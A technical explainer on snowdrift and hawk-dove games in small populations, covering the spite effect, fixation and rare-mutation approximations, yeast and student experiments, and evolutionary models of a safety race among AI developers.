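When k players restrain and the rest race, racers earn c/k more than restrainers. If players only copy those who earn more, nobody copies a restrainer, and restraint disappears once a single racer is present. Even the last restrainer, who earns 1 while racers earn 2, switches to racing, and then everyone earns 0.

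Under best response, by contrast, exactly one restrainer remains. As long as two or more players restrain, each of them would earn more by racing, so they switch to racing one at a time. The last restrainer stays because racing would cut its payoff from b − c = 1 to 0. No racer switches to restraint, because a second restrainer would earn 1.5 instead of 2. The six players earn 11 in total, the most this game allows.

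In one small group, the road is either always clear or always blocked, depending on the learning rule. The large-population equation matches neither result. It predicts that 22 per cent of players show restraint and that the road stays blocked 23 per cent of the time.

### When a lone restrainer can spread

Now suppose that groups of n form at random from a population of Z players, and that only one of the Z players restrains. The restrainer always earns b − c. A racer earns b if the restrainer is one of its n − 1 groupmates, which happens with probability (n − 1)/(Z − 1), and otherwise earns nothing. The restrainer therefore earns more than the average racer when

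b − c > b(n − 1)/(Z − 1),

which rearranges to

(Z − n)/(Z − 1) > c/b.

The left side is the fraction of the benefit that gives the restrainer a lead over its rivals. The restrainer gets b in every game, but the average rival also gets b in a fraction (n − 1)/(Z − 1) of games. In a very large population, the left side is close to 1, and the condition is that the benefit exceeds the cost. When everyone plays in one group, the left side is 0, so no benefit is large enough to meet the condition.

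With six players, the left side is 0.8 for groups of two, 0.6 for groups of three, 0.4 for groups of four and 0.2 for groups of five. If the cost is half the benefit, lone restrainers can spread in groups of two or three but not in larger ones.

Souza and colleagues give formulas for the average payoffs at every other mix when groups form this way. For six players with b = 2 and c = 1, they lead to these results:

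| Group size | Large population | Six players, best response | Six players, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% restrain | 4 restrain | 3 restrain |
| 3 | 44% | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 26% | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 22% | 1 | 0 |

The imitation column shows where average payoffs are equal, ignoring chance for now. Under best response, someone restrains at every group size, because a player whose rivals would all race gains b − c by restraining. The player makes this choice regardless of how much its rivals gain.

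For imitators, the correction shrinks as the population grows. In groups of five with the same cost ratio, payoffs balance at 13 per cent restrainers in a population of 10, 20 per cent in a population of 20 and 23 per cent in a population of 50, compared with 26 per cent in a very large one. Each population has about 1.3 fewer restrainers than the large-population share would give, which is half of the expected number in a population of 10 but only about a tenth in a population of 50. In a population of nine or fewer, a lone restrainer no longer earns more than the racers.

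### Why harming rivals can pay

Souza and colleagues trace this effect to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who described it in 1970 and called it spite. Hamilton argued that in a small population, an animal is less closely related to the others than to the population as a whole, which includes itself, so harming the others can help its own genes spread.

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) builds the effect into the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. In a finite population, a newcomer never plays against itself, but the residents sometimes play against it. The test for stability therefore compares the newcomer's payoff with resident payoffs that the newcomer has affected. Schaffer found that a stable strategy raises a player's own payoff and lowers its competitors' payoffs, and that lowering competitors' payoffs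 matters more as the population shrinks.

The two-driver game shows the size of the effect. With b = 2 and c = 1, the strategy that no single newcomer can beat is to restrain with probability

(Z − 3)/(1.5(Z − 2)).

This is two thirds in a very large population, 63 per cent with 20 players, one half with six and zero with three.

A year later, Schaffer applied the idea to companies in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989). He showed that when firms have market power, a firm can give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals more, and so become likelier to survive than they are. This is a counterexample to Milton Friedman's argument that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximise profit. The last restrainer among the six developers does the same thing when it starts racing, losing 1 while each of its five rivals loses 2.

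Other models of small groups of competitors give similar results. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) applied Schaffer's definition to small sets of countries that can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. Under this definition, countries reject more of the possible peaceful divisions than at the Nash equilibrium, where each country does the best it can for itself given what the others do. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* similarly reports that when contests are costly to enter, players enter more often and put in more effort than at the Nash equilibrium.

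All these results depend on measuring success relative to rivals. By this standard, a company that loses half its profit does well if its rivals lose everything, though its shareholders may care more about its absolute profit.

### Tasks that need several restrainers

Souza and colleagues also studied small populations in which the task needs a minimum number of restrainers. They took 50 players, a task that needs five restrainers and a benefit of five times the cost, and compared groups of 10, 20 and 40. The range of mixes in which restrainers earn more than racers shrank as the groups grew. Their formulas give these values:

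| Group size | Number of restrainers at which restraint earns more | Stable mix, 50 players | Stable mix, very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 to 36 | 73% | 78% |
| 20 | 6 to 18 | 38% | 44% |
| 40 | 5 to 7 | 15% | 24% |

The share of restrainers falls from 73 to 15 per cent mostly because of group size, since it also falls steeply in a very large population. The small population lowers the share by another five to nine percentage points, which is a minor correction in groups of 10 but removes more than a third of the restrainers in groups of 40. If all 50 members of the population play together, racers earn more whatever the mix of strategies, and restraint dies out.

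Souza and colleagues apply this to their example of an Amish community building a church. Everyone in the community is called on to help and everyone benefits, so their model predicts that spite would undermine the effort. They suggest this may be why such communities often enforce participation. Their model does not include enforcement.

### Small adjustments in a small population

The same factor appears when players choose how much to contribute. In a very large population, the common level stops changing where the added benefit of a small extra contribution equals its added cost. Molina and Earn show that in a finite population the condition is

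((Z − n)/(Z − 1)) B′(nX) = C′(X).

The reason is also the same. A player who contributes slightly more gains B′, but so does everyone else in its group. This gain improves the player's relative position only by the amount it exceeds the average gain of its rivals.

With the curves from the previous section's worked example, pairs in a very large population settle at a contribution of 0.6. The contribution is 0.53 in a population of 20, 0.47 in a population of 12, and 0.19 in a population of six. With five players or fewer, it falls to zero.

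Molina and Earn also found a problem that a larger population does not necessarily solve. A new behaviour that earns less than the common one while it is rare dies out in a very large population, but in a finite population it can spread by luck until it is common enough to earn more. They therefore ask two questions, which can have different answers: whether a new behaviour does worse while rare, and whether its chance of taking over is below 1/Z, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference.

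In Molina and Earn's example, groups of five form from a population of 200 players who each contribute about 0.257. They calculate that a single player who contributes slightly more or less earns less than the others, but two or more who make the same change earn more than the others. They ran ten million simulations for each alternative contribution and confirmed that it took over the population in more than one run in 200.

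This example is special, however, because each extra unit of contribution adds more benefit than the one before. By the second condition in the previous section, small steps then lead away from the resting level, so a population would be at that level only if it started there.

Their result for large populations is more general. Suppose the large-population test says that a common level is stable. Molina and Earn show that the sign of

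(2n − 1)B″(nX) − C″(X)

then determines whether this can be trusted. If it is negative, the level is stable in every sufficiently large population, whatever the selection process, by which they mean the exact rule that turns payoff differences into changes in numbers. If it is positive, small changes are likelier than 1/Z to take over under some processes and less likely under others, however large the population.

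The second case cannot occur when the benefit curve flattens, because B″ is then negative. Multiplying B″ by 2n − 1 makes the expression more negative than B″ − C″, which is already negative at a stable level. The choice of process therefore matters only when benefits accelerate, and Molina and Earn offer no rule of thumb for how large a population has to be in that case.

### How chance ends a mix

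So far, average payoffs have determined how the population changes. In a finite population, players sometimes copy a less successful strategy or happen to meet only one type, so the number of restrainers fluctuates around the stable mix. If that number reaches zero or Z, imitators have no other strategy to copy. Without new variation, every finite population of imitators eventually ends up with a single strategy, an outcome called fixation.

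Traulsen and Hauert derive the chance that a single restrainer takes over a population of racers. Let γ_k be the probability that the number of restrainers falls from k to k − 1 in one step, divided by the probability that it rises to k + 1. The chance of takeover is

ρ = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(Z−1)).

If payoffs make no difference, every γ is 1 and ρ is 1/Z. Under the Fermi rule, γ_k is e^(−w(f_restrain − f_race)), where w is the selection strength and the payoffs are those with k restrainers. For six players with b = 2, c = 1 and w = 1, the formula gives these chances, which would all be 17 per cent without selection:

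| Group size | One restrainer takes over from racers | One racer takes over from restrainers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 3% | 30% |

In groups of three, a lone restrainer earns more than the racers around it, but restraint takes over less often than it would by chance because racers earn more once two players restrain. The invasion condition shows only whether restraint can begin to spread.

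Traulsen and Hauert note that, in games with a stable mix of strategies, the average time until one strategy takes over the whole population (fixation) grows exponentially with both population size and selection strength. They warn that individual runs vary widely around this average.

For pairs with the same payoffs and selection strength, a population of six that starts at the stable mix becomes uniform after about 12 comparisons per player. By chance alone, this would take about seven, so selection hardly protects the mix at this size. With 60 players, the mix lasts about 1,400 comparisons per player, and with 120 it lasts about 140,000, which makes it permanent for most practical purposes.

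Which strategy survives depends on the mix, because chance usually eliminates the rarer one. In a large population with these payoffs, the rarer strategy is racing when players meet in pairs and restraint when they meet in groups of five.

### When players enter and leave

These models replace every player that disappears, so the population stays the same size even if everyone is doing badly. In *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015) let the population size change. Players reproduce and die at constant rates. They also compete in pairs, and a higher payoff makes a player less likely to die in that competition.

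The effect on the mix of restrainers and racers can be large. In the snowdrift example, the benefit is 1.5, the cost is 1, and two racers who meet get 0.05 each. The replicator equation gives about 47 per cent restrainers. When the population size can change, there are about 964 restrainers and 18 racers, or 98 per cent restrainers. Competition between two racers is 20 times as deadly as competition between two restrainers, which keeps the number of racers low. A population of racers alone would number about 50, compared with 1,000 for restrainers alone.

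The 18 racers are then much more likely to die out by chance than the 964 restrainers. A new racer would still have an advantage and could start the mix again. Huang and colleagues point out that the whole population eventually dies out, although this takes extremely long when the population is large.

The size of this effect depends on how dangerous racing each other is to the racers. If two racers get 0.25 each instead of 0.05, the model's equations give 750 restrainers and 125 racers. Companies do fail and leave the market, but the model would fit AI developers only if racing each other made failure much more likely. The model also assumes that every new player behaves like the one it descends from, whereas the founders of a new company can choose either strategy.

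### The rare-mutation shortcut

Players may also try a strategy that they haven't seen anyone use successfully. Biologists call this mutation, and for companies it means experimenting. Even a little mutation keeps either strategy from being lost for good, and a modeller can then ask how much time the population spends at each mix of the two.

Many papers simplify this question by assuming that experiments are extremely rare. The population then always becomes uniform before the next experiment, so it is enough to track jumps from one uniform state to another. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, for example, uses the shortcut because its 16 strategies would otherwise produce too many possible mixes to analyse. With two strategies, the share of time in which everyone restrains is

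ρ_restrain/(ρ_restrain + ρ_race),

where each ρ is the chance that a single player with that strategy takes over. Six developers in one group would spend 9 per cent of the time all restraining and 91 per cent all racing.

The formula assumes that players try both strategies equally often. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* shows that unequal rates matter even when both are tiny. With equal rates, a population of six playing in pairs spends half its time with everyone restrained and half with everyone racing. The share of time in full restraint drops to a third if racers try restraint half as often as restrainers try racing.

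A more serious problem for snowdrift games is that the shortcut leaves out the stable mix. Under the Fermi rule with a shared cost, the logarithm of ρ_restrain/ρ_race works out to

w[b(Z − n) − c(Z·H_n − 1)]/n,

where H_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For large populations, this is positive when b/c exceeds H_n, the condition for imitators that Du and colleagues compared with aspiration learning.

The shortcut's result can be far from the actual mix. With 60 players, b = 2, c = 1 and w = 1, the shortcut puts the population in full restraint all but about a millionth of the time when they play in pairs, and in full racing more than 99 per cent of the time when they play in groups of five. But the average payoffs balance at 65 per cent restrainers for pairs and 24 per cent for groups of five. Unless experiments are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time close to those mixes.

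Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, worked out how rare experiments have to be. For two-player games without a stable mix, a rate well below 1/(Z ln Z) is enough, which is about one in 250 updates for 60 players. For games with a stable mix, they found that the rate has to be below a bound of the order of e^(−Z)/√Z, which shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The mix lasts so long that another experiment nearly always comes before it ends.

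Their bound shows how the limit changes with population size, but the limit's exact value also depends on the payoffs and selection strength. In the example with pairs, the population is mixed half the time when there is about one experiment in 50 updates for six players, one in 32,000 for 60 and one in six million for 120. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* describes the same kind of boundary, a critical mutation rate above which the population is mostly mixed and below which it is mostly uniform.

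The shortcut is safer in two situations. The first is when selection is so weak that w times Z is about 1, where Wu and colleagues found that the milder bound applies to all two-player games. The second is when the population is very small, because mixes then end quickly. But even six players interacting in pairs would be mixed about a third of the time if they experimented in one update out of a hundred.

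Models with separate populations of leaders and followers need similar care. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) notes that two populations could keep each other at a mix of strategies, and that the shortcut would then also need a stricter limit on experiments. A modeller who reads that a population "restrains 90 per cent of the time" should check whether the figure comes from this shortcut. If it does, it may mean that everyone restrains at once for 90 per cent of the time, even in a game where a lasting split between restrainers and racers is more likely.

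## Checking the predicted mix against experiments

The predictions so far come from equations and simulations in which every player follows a rule that the modeller chose. Biologists and economists have set up snowdrift games with living players to see whether restrainers and racers coexist. They usually do, and in one laboratory experiment the average mix came within three percentage points of the prediction. It is less clear whether the same players keep restraining themselves, or how they learned to.

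### Yeast that share their sugar

The food-releasing enzyme in the earlier yeast example is invertase, which splits sucrose (table sugar) into simpler sugars near the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this research, the cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, and other cells can use the rest. Cells that produce the enzyme are therefore restrainers, and cells that live off them are racers.

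Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, grew normal yeast, which produces invertase, together with a "cheat" strain that could not. The payoff was growth. Over a wide range of conditions, whichever strain was rare grew faster, so cultures that began with few producers or few cheats moved towards a mix of the two. They then raised the cost of producing invertase by limiting histidine, which the producers needed from outside and the cheats could make themselves, and this left fewer producers.

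They explained the coexistence with a model in which extra sugar brings diminishing returns. In a simplified version, a share x of cells produce sugar, each cheat gets 0.99x units and each producer gets 0.01 more. Producing lowers a cell's growth by 0.02. If growth were otherwise equal to the sugar a cell gets, the extra 0.01 would never make up for this, and cheats would take over. If growth is instead the square root of the sugar, a lone producer grows 0.08 faster than the cheats, because its own 0.01 units are all the sugar there is, while a producer among producers grows 0.015 slower than a cheat would. The stable mix then has about 6 per cent producers, or about 25 per cent if producing lowers growth by only 0.01.

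The whole culture shares one pool of sugar, like the six developers who all played in a single group, and strains compete on relative growth. Cheats would therefore grow faster at every mix if producers did not capture 1 per cent of the sugar they make. In the simplified model, doubling the captured share to 2 per cent has about the same effect as halving the burden of production. This fits the finding in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, another yeast study. A safety measure that gives its developer even a small private advantage could likewise persist where a purely public one would not.

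Normal yeast cells are also more flexible than the restrainers in most models. They make less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so they cooperate only when competing against cheats, according to the conference abstract *Games microbes play*. The abstract also reports that spatial structure always helped cooperation in the experiment, although theory had predicted that it could hurt cooperation in snowdrift games.

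It is doubtful that the mix exists outside the laboratory. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, described wild yeast as including both producers and non-producers of invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 wild strains they examined made invertase. The laboratory cultures therefore show that a stable mix can arise when both types are present, but not that evolution keeps both in the wild.

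### Students playing hawk-dove

Unlike yeast cells, which compete through growth, people can change their behaviour at any time. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested whether people reach the predicted mix in one population, and whether they divide into roles when there are two populations.

Their hawk-dove payoffs were 15 for a hawk against a dove, 9 for each of two doves, 3 for a dove against a hawk and 0 for each of two hawks. These are the snowdrift payoffs with b = 15 and c = 12, so a third of the players in a single population should be doves, which correspond to restrainers here.

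Seven sessions had 12 students each and one had 10. In each two-minute period, the students could switch actions at any moment and saw their payoffs change at once. In half the periods, everyone played against everyone else. In the other half, the students were split into two groups, and each student played only against members of the opposite group. The students did not know which arrangement they were in, and the payoffs and screen display were the same in both. The table compares the predictions with the estimates for the end of a period.

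| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who restrain | 33% | 31% | 50% | 42% |
| Difference between the two groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Payoff as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality of payoffs (0 = equal) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

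The predicted difference of 21 percentage points in one population is what chance would produce between two halves of such a small group. With two populations, the difference grew throughout the period, until about 72 per cent showed restraint in one group and 12 per cent in the other. Roles therefore partly emerged, as predicted, even though half the players fared badly under them.

Oprea and colleagues randomly assigned players' initial actions in each period, so they could test how much the starting point affects who restrains. When the random start clearly favoured the previous period's division of roles, that division returned in 17 of 19 cases. When it clearly favoured the opposite division, the previous one still returned in 9 of 20 cases. The random start could therefore reverse the roles, but the players' history also affected who restrained.

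Earlier experiments matched the predictions less closely. Oprea and colleagues cite one by Friedman in which students played the same game 10 to 16 times. With one population, fewer than a third of runs came within one player of the predicted mix. With two populations, only 14 per cent came within one player of the predicted roles. The chance to adjust continuously may explain much of the later success. Companies that choose a safety policy once a year have far fewer chances to adjust.

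Later work examined cases between one population and two. In *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk–dove games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) let players meet both their own group and the other one, and identified a third kind of outcome between a common mix and full specialisation. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) then tested 48 variants of such games in continuous time. Their theory includes outcomes in which one population mixes while the other always takes the same action. The observations largely confirmed the theory, with some systematic deviations.

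### Who enters the market

An average can be stable whether or not the same people restrain every time. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) examines which of these happens. Six students chose, 100 times in a row, whether to enter a market. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a lone entrant, $8.20 each to two entrants, $6.20 each to three, and so on down to 20 cents each if all six entered. Like the congestion games described earlier, this game has the sign pattern of a snowdrift game.

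If all six students randomised in the same way, each would enter 22 per cent of the time, giving 1.32 entrants on average. Alternatively, two students could always enter while the other four always stayed out. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two common models of learning, reinforcement learning and fictitious play, lead to fixed roles in the long run, apart from occasional mistakes in one of the models. In fictitious play, players also consider what they would have earned from the action they did not choose. Roles become fixed in both models because each student can adapt to the other five, just as separate populations can adapt to each other in the hawk-dove game.

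The experimenters ran three sessions with each of three levels of information. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. The index of sorting is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if the same two students always enter.

| What students learned after each round | Average number of entrants | Index of sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 1.83 | 0.52 |
| The number of entrants and the payoffs | 2.25 | 0.45 |
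| Also what each individual had chosen | 2.09 | 0.58 |

The students settled into fixed roles most clearly when they could see who had entered. In one of these sessions, the same two students entered in each of the last 46 rounds. In another, stable roles lasted for the final 15 rounds, and in the third they held for only seven. Students who knew only their own payoffs also moved towards fixed roles by the end, although they did not know that they were playing a game with others.

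Sorting is not guaranteed, however. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports an experiment in which the number of entrants the market could support kept changing, and large differences between individuals did not fade with practice. Duffy and Hopkins note that in earlier experiments the average number of entrants was often close to equilibrium, although individual behaviour was not. They also suggest that frequent changes to the game make it harder for players to settle into roles. AI developers can usually see which rivals have released a model, which should help them sort, but the payoffs in their market keep changing.

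### The snowdrift game in pairs and groups

*Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007) compared the snowdrift game with the prisoner's dilemma. The 96 students played in pairs, 24 pairs for each game, and kept the same anonymous partner for 12 rounds. The snowdrift game had a benefit of 300 and a cost of 200, so the predicted share of restraint in a single encounter is one half. The students showed restraint 48 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma they did so 29 per cent of the time, although the prediction for a single encounter is zero.

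The close match in the snowdrift game is weaker evidence than it looks, because players who tossed a coin would also restrain half the time. The students did restrain less often in the prisoner's dilemma, which shows that they responded to the game they were in. But a repeated game with one partner allows strategies that a single encounter does not, such as rewarding or punishing earlier choices. Of the 48 students in the snowdrift game, 29 roughly followed one of two known strategies of this kind. One copies the partner's last move, and the other repeats a move after a high payoff and switches after a low one.

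Pairs could have earned an average of 200 per player per round by taking turns or settling into fixed roles, so that someone always shovelled. The students earned about 145, so nobody shovelled in about 27 per cent of rounds. The result would be the same if two players each shovelled independently 48 per cent of the time. Even with a fixed partner, then, the average pair did no better than chance at avoiding the worst outcome. Only the four highest earners in each game won money, which may have changed how the students played.

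Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, varied the cost, which the experiments with other students had kept fixed. Students were placed in fixed groups of five, and each played the snowdrift game with the other four members. Restraint fell as the cost-to-benefit ratio rose, as the theory predicts. The share of students who raced in every round grew from zero to 25 per cent, while the share who always restrained fell from 10 per cent to zero. Most students therefore changed their behaviour from round to round, unlike the fixed entrants in the market experiment. At a ratio of 0.8, about a fifth of groups had no restrainer in a given round. The game used the two-player payoffs, so it doesn't test the formulas for a single job shared by five.

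Jiang and colleagues also let restrainers pay to fine racers. When restraint was cheap, fines of 2 and 4 both led to about 77 per cent restraint, but students earned less with the larger fine. When restraint was costly, the larger fine got more racers to switch. The smaller fine raised restraint somewhat but left the average student worse off than with no fines.

### Evidence about the learning rule

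Different learning rules can lead to nearly the same mix, so a correct average does not identify the rule, but small populations can help distinguish them. With 12 players and the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, best response leads to four doves, while imitation of those who earn more leads to three because of the spite effect. The observed share of 31 per cent is about 3.7 doves, which is closer to best response. But the students saw only their opponents' average payoff, which made it hard to copy successful individuals, so the result may reflect the information they had more than how people prefer to learn.

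Random mistakes could explain why the two groups in that experiment did not separate completely. Under the logit rule, a noise level of about 1.9 produces roughly the observed split. But the same noise in one population would give 41 per cent doves, well above the 31 per cent observed. The groups were still moving apart when each period ended, so lack of time is at least as plausible an explanation. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) does report both signs of noise in its own hawk-dove data. Compared with the replicator equation's predictions, there were fewer hawks when players mostly met their own group, and roles were less extreme when they mostly met the other group.

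The market experiment gives the most direct evidence on how people learn. When students knew only their own payoffs, their past earnings from entering predicted whether they would enter again. When they also knew the payoff table and the number of entrants, the amount they could have earned by entering predicted their choices better, and their actual earnings from entry added little. People therefore used whatever information they had, so a single learning rule probably won't fit every setting.

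Neither learning model explains why knowing who had entered made such a difference, since that knowledge doesn't change what a player should expect to earn. Duffy and Hopkins considered whether some students entered repeatedly at a loss to drive others out. They found one likely case, where three students competed for two places and their average payoff fell to $6.20 before one gave up. Frontier developers can easily identify each other, so trying to win the racing role by wearing rivals down could matter more for them than these learning models allow.

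More recent experiments go beyond the snowdrift game. In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024) changed a game's dynamics to steer players towards a chosen equilibrium. The long-run distribution of strategies, the cycles and the speed of convergence all agreed with evolutionary theory. *Eigenmanifold in Game* (2026) extends laboratory tests of game dynamics to continuous strategies. These experiments test the equations in general more than the predicted mix of strategies in a snowdrift game.

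### Conditions the experiments left out

None of the experiments with people varied the number of players who share one job, so they don't test the prediction that larger groups restrain less. They also didn't use tasks that need several players to show restraint. Within each experiment, all players had the same payoffs, whereas a delay may harm one AI developer far more than another.

The largest difference between these experiments and a dangerous technology is that the students could fail without serious harm and play again. Two hawks earned nothing until one of them switched, and a crowded market cost its entrants a few dollars in a round that might not count towards their pay. The players learned partly from these failures. In the snowdrift game of Kümmerli and colleagues, nobody restrained in about 27 per cent of rounds. If the first such round had ended the game, and rounds were independent,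 only about 2 per cent of pairs would have completed all 12. People who knew that one such round would end the game would presumably have restrained more, but they could not have learned to do so from failure.

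## Reading the evolutionary models of the AI race

Evolutionary game theorists have modelled the AI race directly since 2019, and experiments published in 2026 had people and language models play versions of it. These models rarely contain a snowdrift game among AI developers. If the winner takes a large prize, the sign rule gives either universal racing or a tipping point. A stable mix of restrainers and racers appears in very long races, where the prize hardly matters, but even those games usually fail the other conditions for a snowdrift game.

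### Safe and unsafe teams

Most of this work starts from the model in *To regulate or not* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). Two teams compete to reach "AI supremacy" in some field, which brings a prize B. A team that follows safety precautions (a restrainer) needs W rounds to get there, at a cost c per round. A team that ignores them (a racer) avoids that cost and works s times as fast. Along the way, the teams share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed.

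Cutting corners carries two risks. In each round, monitors catch an unsafe team with probability m, and it then earns nothing from the market in that round. An unsafe team also has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Team | Rival | From the market | From the prize | Share kept, allowing for setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
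| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | B/(2W) | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | mb + (1 − m)b/(s + 1) − c | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − m)sb/(s + 1) | sB/W | 1 − p |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − m²)b/2 | sB/(2W) | 1 − p |

The speed s appears in the prize column because a faster team collects the prize in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth more per round.

Han and colleagues put 100 such teams in a population (Z = 100) and let them copy each other by the Fermi rule. They also included a conditional strategy, which plays safe in the first round and then repeats its rival's previous move. In most runs, they set b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000.

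### Three zones

When W is small, the prize is worth far more per round than the market, and only the prize column matters. Universal safety then pays B/(2W) and universal racing pays (1 − p)sB/(2W). Safety is better for the teams when

p > 1 − 1/s.

A second boundary shows which strategy is likelier to take over. Han and colleagues compare the chance that one safe team takes over a population of racers with the chance of the reverse. In a large population, safety has the advantage if its payoffs against the two kinds of rival add up to more than the racers' payoffs do. The safe payoffs add up to B/(2W) and the unsafe ones to 3(1− p)sB/(2W), so the condition is

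p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, setback risks of 33 and 78 per cent divide the model into three zones. Racing takes over in the "innovation zone", below 33 per cent, and also gives the teams a higher payoff there. Racing also takes over in the "dilemma zone", between 33 and 78 per cent, although universal safety would give a higher payoff. Safety gives the higher payoff in the "compliance zone", above 78 per cent, and tends to take over. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce safety only in the dilemma zone.

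That advice depends on whose payoffs count. The boundary of the innovation zone is set by comparing the teams' own earnings, so a 30 per cent chance of a setback is acceptable if the work goes one and a half times as fast. If the setback were an accident that harmed the public, the zone in which racing is better for everyone would be smaller or might not exist. Han and colleagues did test a version in which a setback also reduces or wipes out a safe rival's earnings. The boundaries did not move, because a safe team that has lost the prize has few earnings left to lose.

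### Why a large prize rules out a mix

The gain sequence has two entries when two teams meet. Measured in units of B/W, they are

d_0 = −(1 − p)s/2 and d_1 = 1/2 − (1 − p)s.

The first is negative at any setback risk p below 100 per cent. If the small market earnings are included, it turns positive when a setback is almost certain, and safety then takes over completely. The second is positive when p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67 per cent for s = 1.5. Below that risk, both are negative and racing takes over. Above it, the first is negative and the second is positive, which means there is a tipping point.

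A snowdrift game requires that mutual racing be worse for a player than being the only one to hold back. In this model, however, a setback can at worst reduce a team's earnings to zero, and a safe team that loses the race gets roughly zero anyway. A team that faces a racer therefore loses almost nothing by racing too.

The tipping point also helps explain the 78 per cent boundary. If a = (1 − p)s, the share of safe teams at the tipping point is a/(1 − a). This is 82 per cent at a setback risk of 70 per cent, 50 per cent at a risk of 78 per cent, and 18 per cent at a risk of 90 per cent. A population that starts evenly divided therefore moves towards racing below the boundary and towards safety above it. Between risks of 67 and 78 per cent, which belong to the dilemma zone, a large population that already plays safe would tend to stay safe. A regulator there might need to establish safety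 only once, whereas below 67 per cent it would have to keep enforcing it.

Han and colleagues also extend the model to n teams. The first boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, but the second rises to 1 − 1/(n H_n s), where H_n is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Applying the sign rule to the same payoffs gives a minus for every entry except possibly the last, which is positive when p exceeds 1 − 1/(ns). For s = 1.5, counting only the prize, the results are:

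| Teams in one race | Universal safety is stable above a setback risk of | Safety is likelier to take over above | Tipping point at a setback risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 78% | 18% safe |
| 3 | 78% | 88% | 52% safe |
| 5 | 87% | 94% | 87% safe |
| 10 | 93% | 98% | None: racing takes over |

A single unsafe team takes the prize from all the safe ones, so a team benefits from being safe only if every other team is safe too. Adding players can therefore eliminate restraint, unlike in the crossroads game.

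### A mix in the long race

When W is very large, the prize adds almost nothing per round, so payoffs depend almost entirely on the market. Suppose monitors catch unsafe teams 30 per cent of the time and the setback risk is 35 per cent, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 as before. A safe team earns 2 − 1 = 1 against a safe rival. Against an unsafe rival, it gets the whole market when monitors catch the rival and two fifths otherwise, so it earns 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.6 − 1 = 1.32. An unsafe team earns 0.65 × 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.092 against a safe rival and 0.65 × 0.91 × 2 = 1.183 against an unsafe rival.

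| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team earns | 1 | 1.32 |
| Unsafe team earns | 1.092 | 1.183 |

The gain from safety is 0.137 against an unsafe rival and −0.092 against a safe one, so each strategy does better when it is rare. By the two-player formula, the stable mix is 0.137/(0.137 + 0.092), or about 60 per cent safe teams. At this level of monitoring, a stable mix exists for setback risks between about 27 and 40 per cent.

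This is still not a snowdrift game, because teams earn more when they all race (1.183 each) than when they all play safe (1 each). Playing safe doesn't help the other team either. Safe and unsafe teams both earn more against an unsafe rival, because monitors sometimes remove that rival from the market. At the stable mix every team earns about 1.13, but the average payoff would be highest if only about a tenth of teams played safe. Judged by the teams' own payoffs, the stable mix has too much restraint, whereas a snowdrift game always settles on too little.

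Han and colleagues would place this case in the dilemma zone of the long race, where they recommend encouraging risk-taking. Like their recommendation for the innovation zone, this one does not count harm to people outside the industry.

These equations can produce a snowdrift game, but it is hard to find. With a detection rate of 16 per cent and a setback risk of 50 per cent, the payoff is 1.008 for racing against a safe rival, 1 for mutual safety, 0.984 for safety against a racer, and 0.974 for mutual racing. These payoffs are in the snowdrift order, and the stable mix has 55 per cent safe teams. For these values of b, c and s, the detection rate has to be between about 15 and 17 per cent and the setback risk within about two percentage points of 50 per cent. The payoffs are then so close that teams imitating more successful rivals would hardly distinguish them.

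With more teams, a long race becomes even less like a snowdrift game. The teams share one market, but each bears the full cost of safety, so universal safety can beat universal racing only if b is greater than nc. When b is 4 and c is 1, this condition fails with four or more teams.

### What the published method would show

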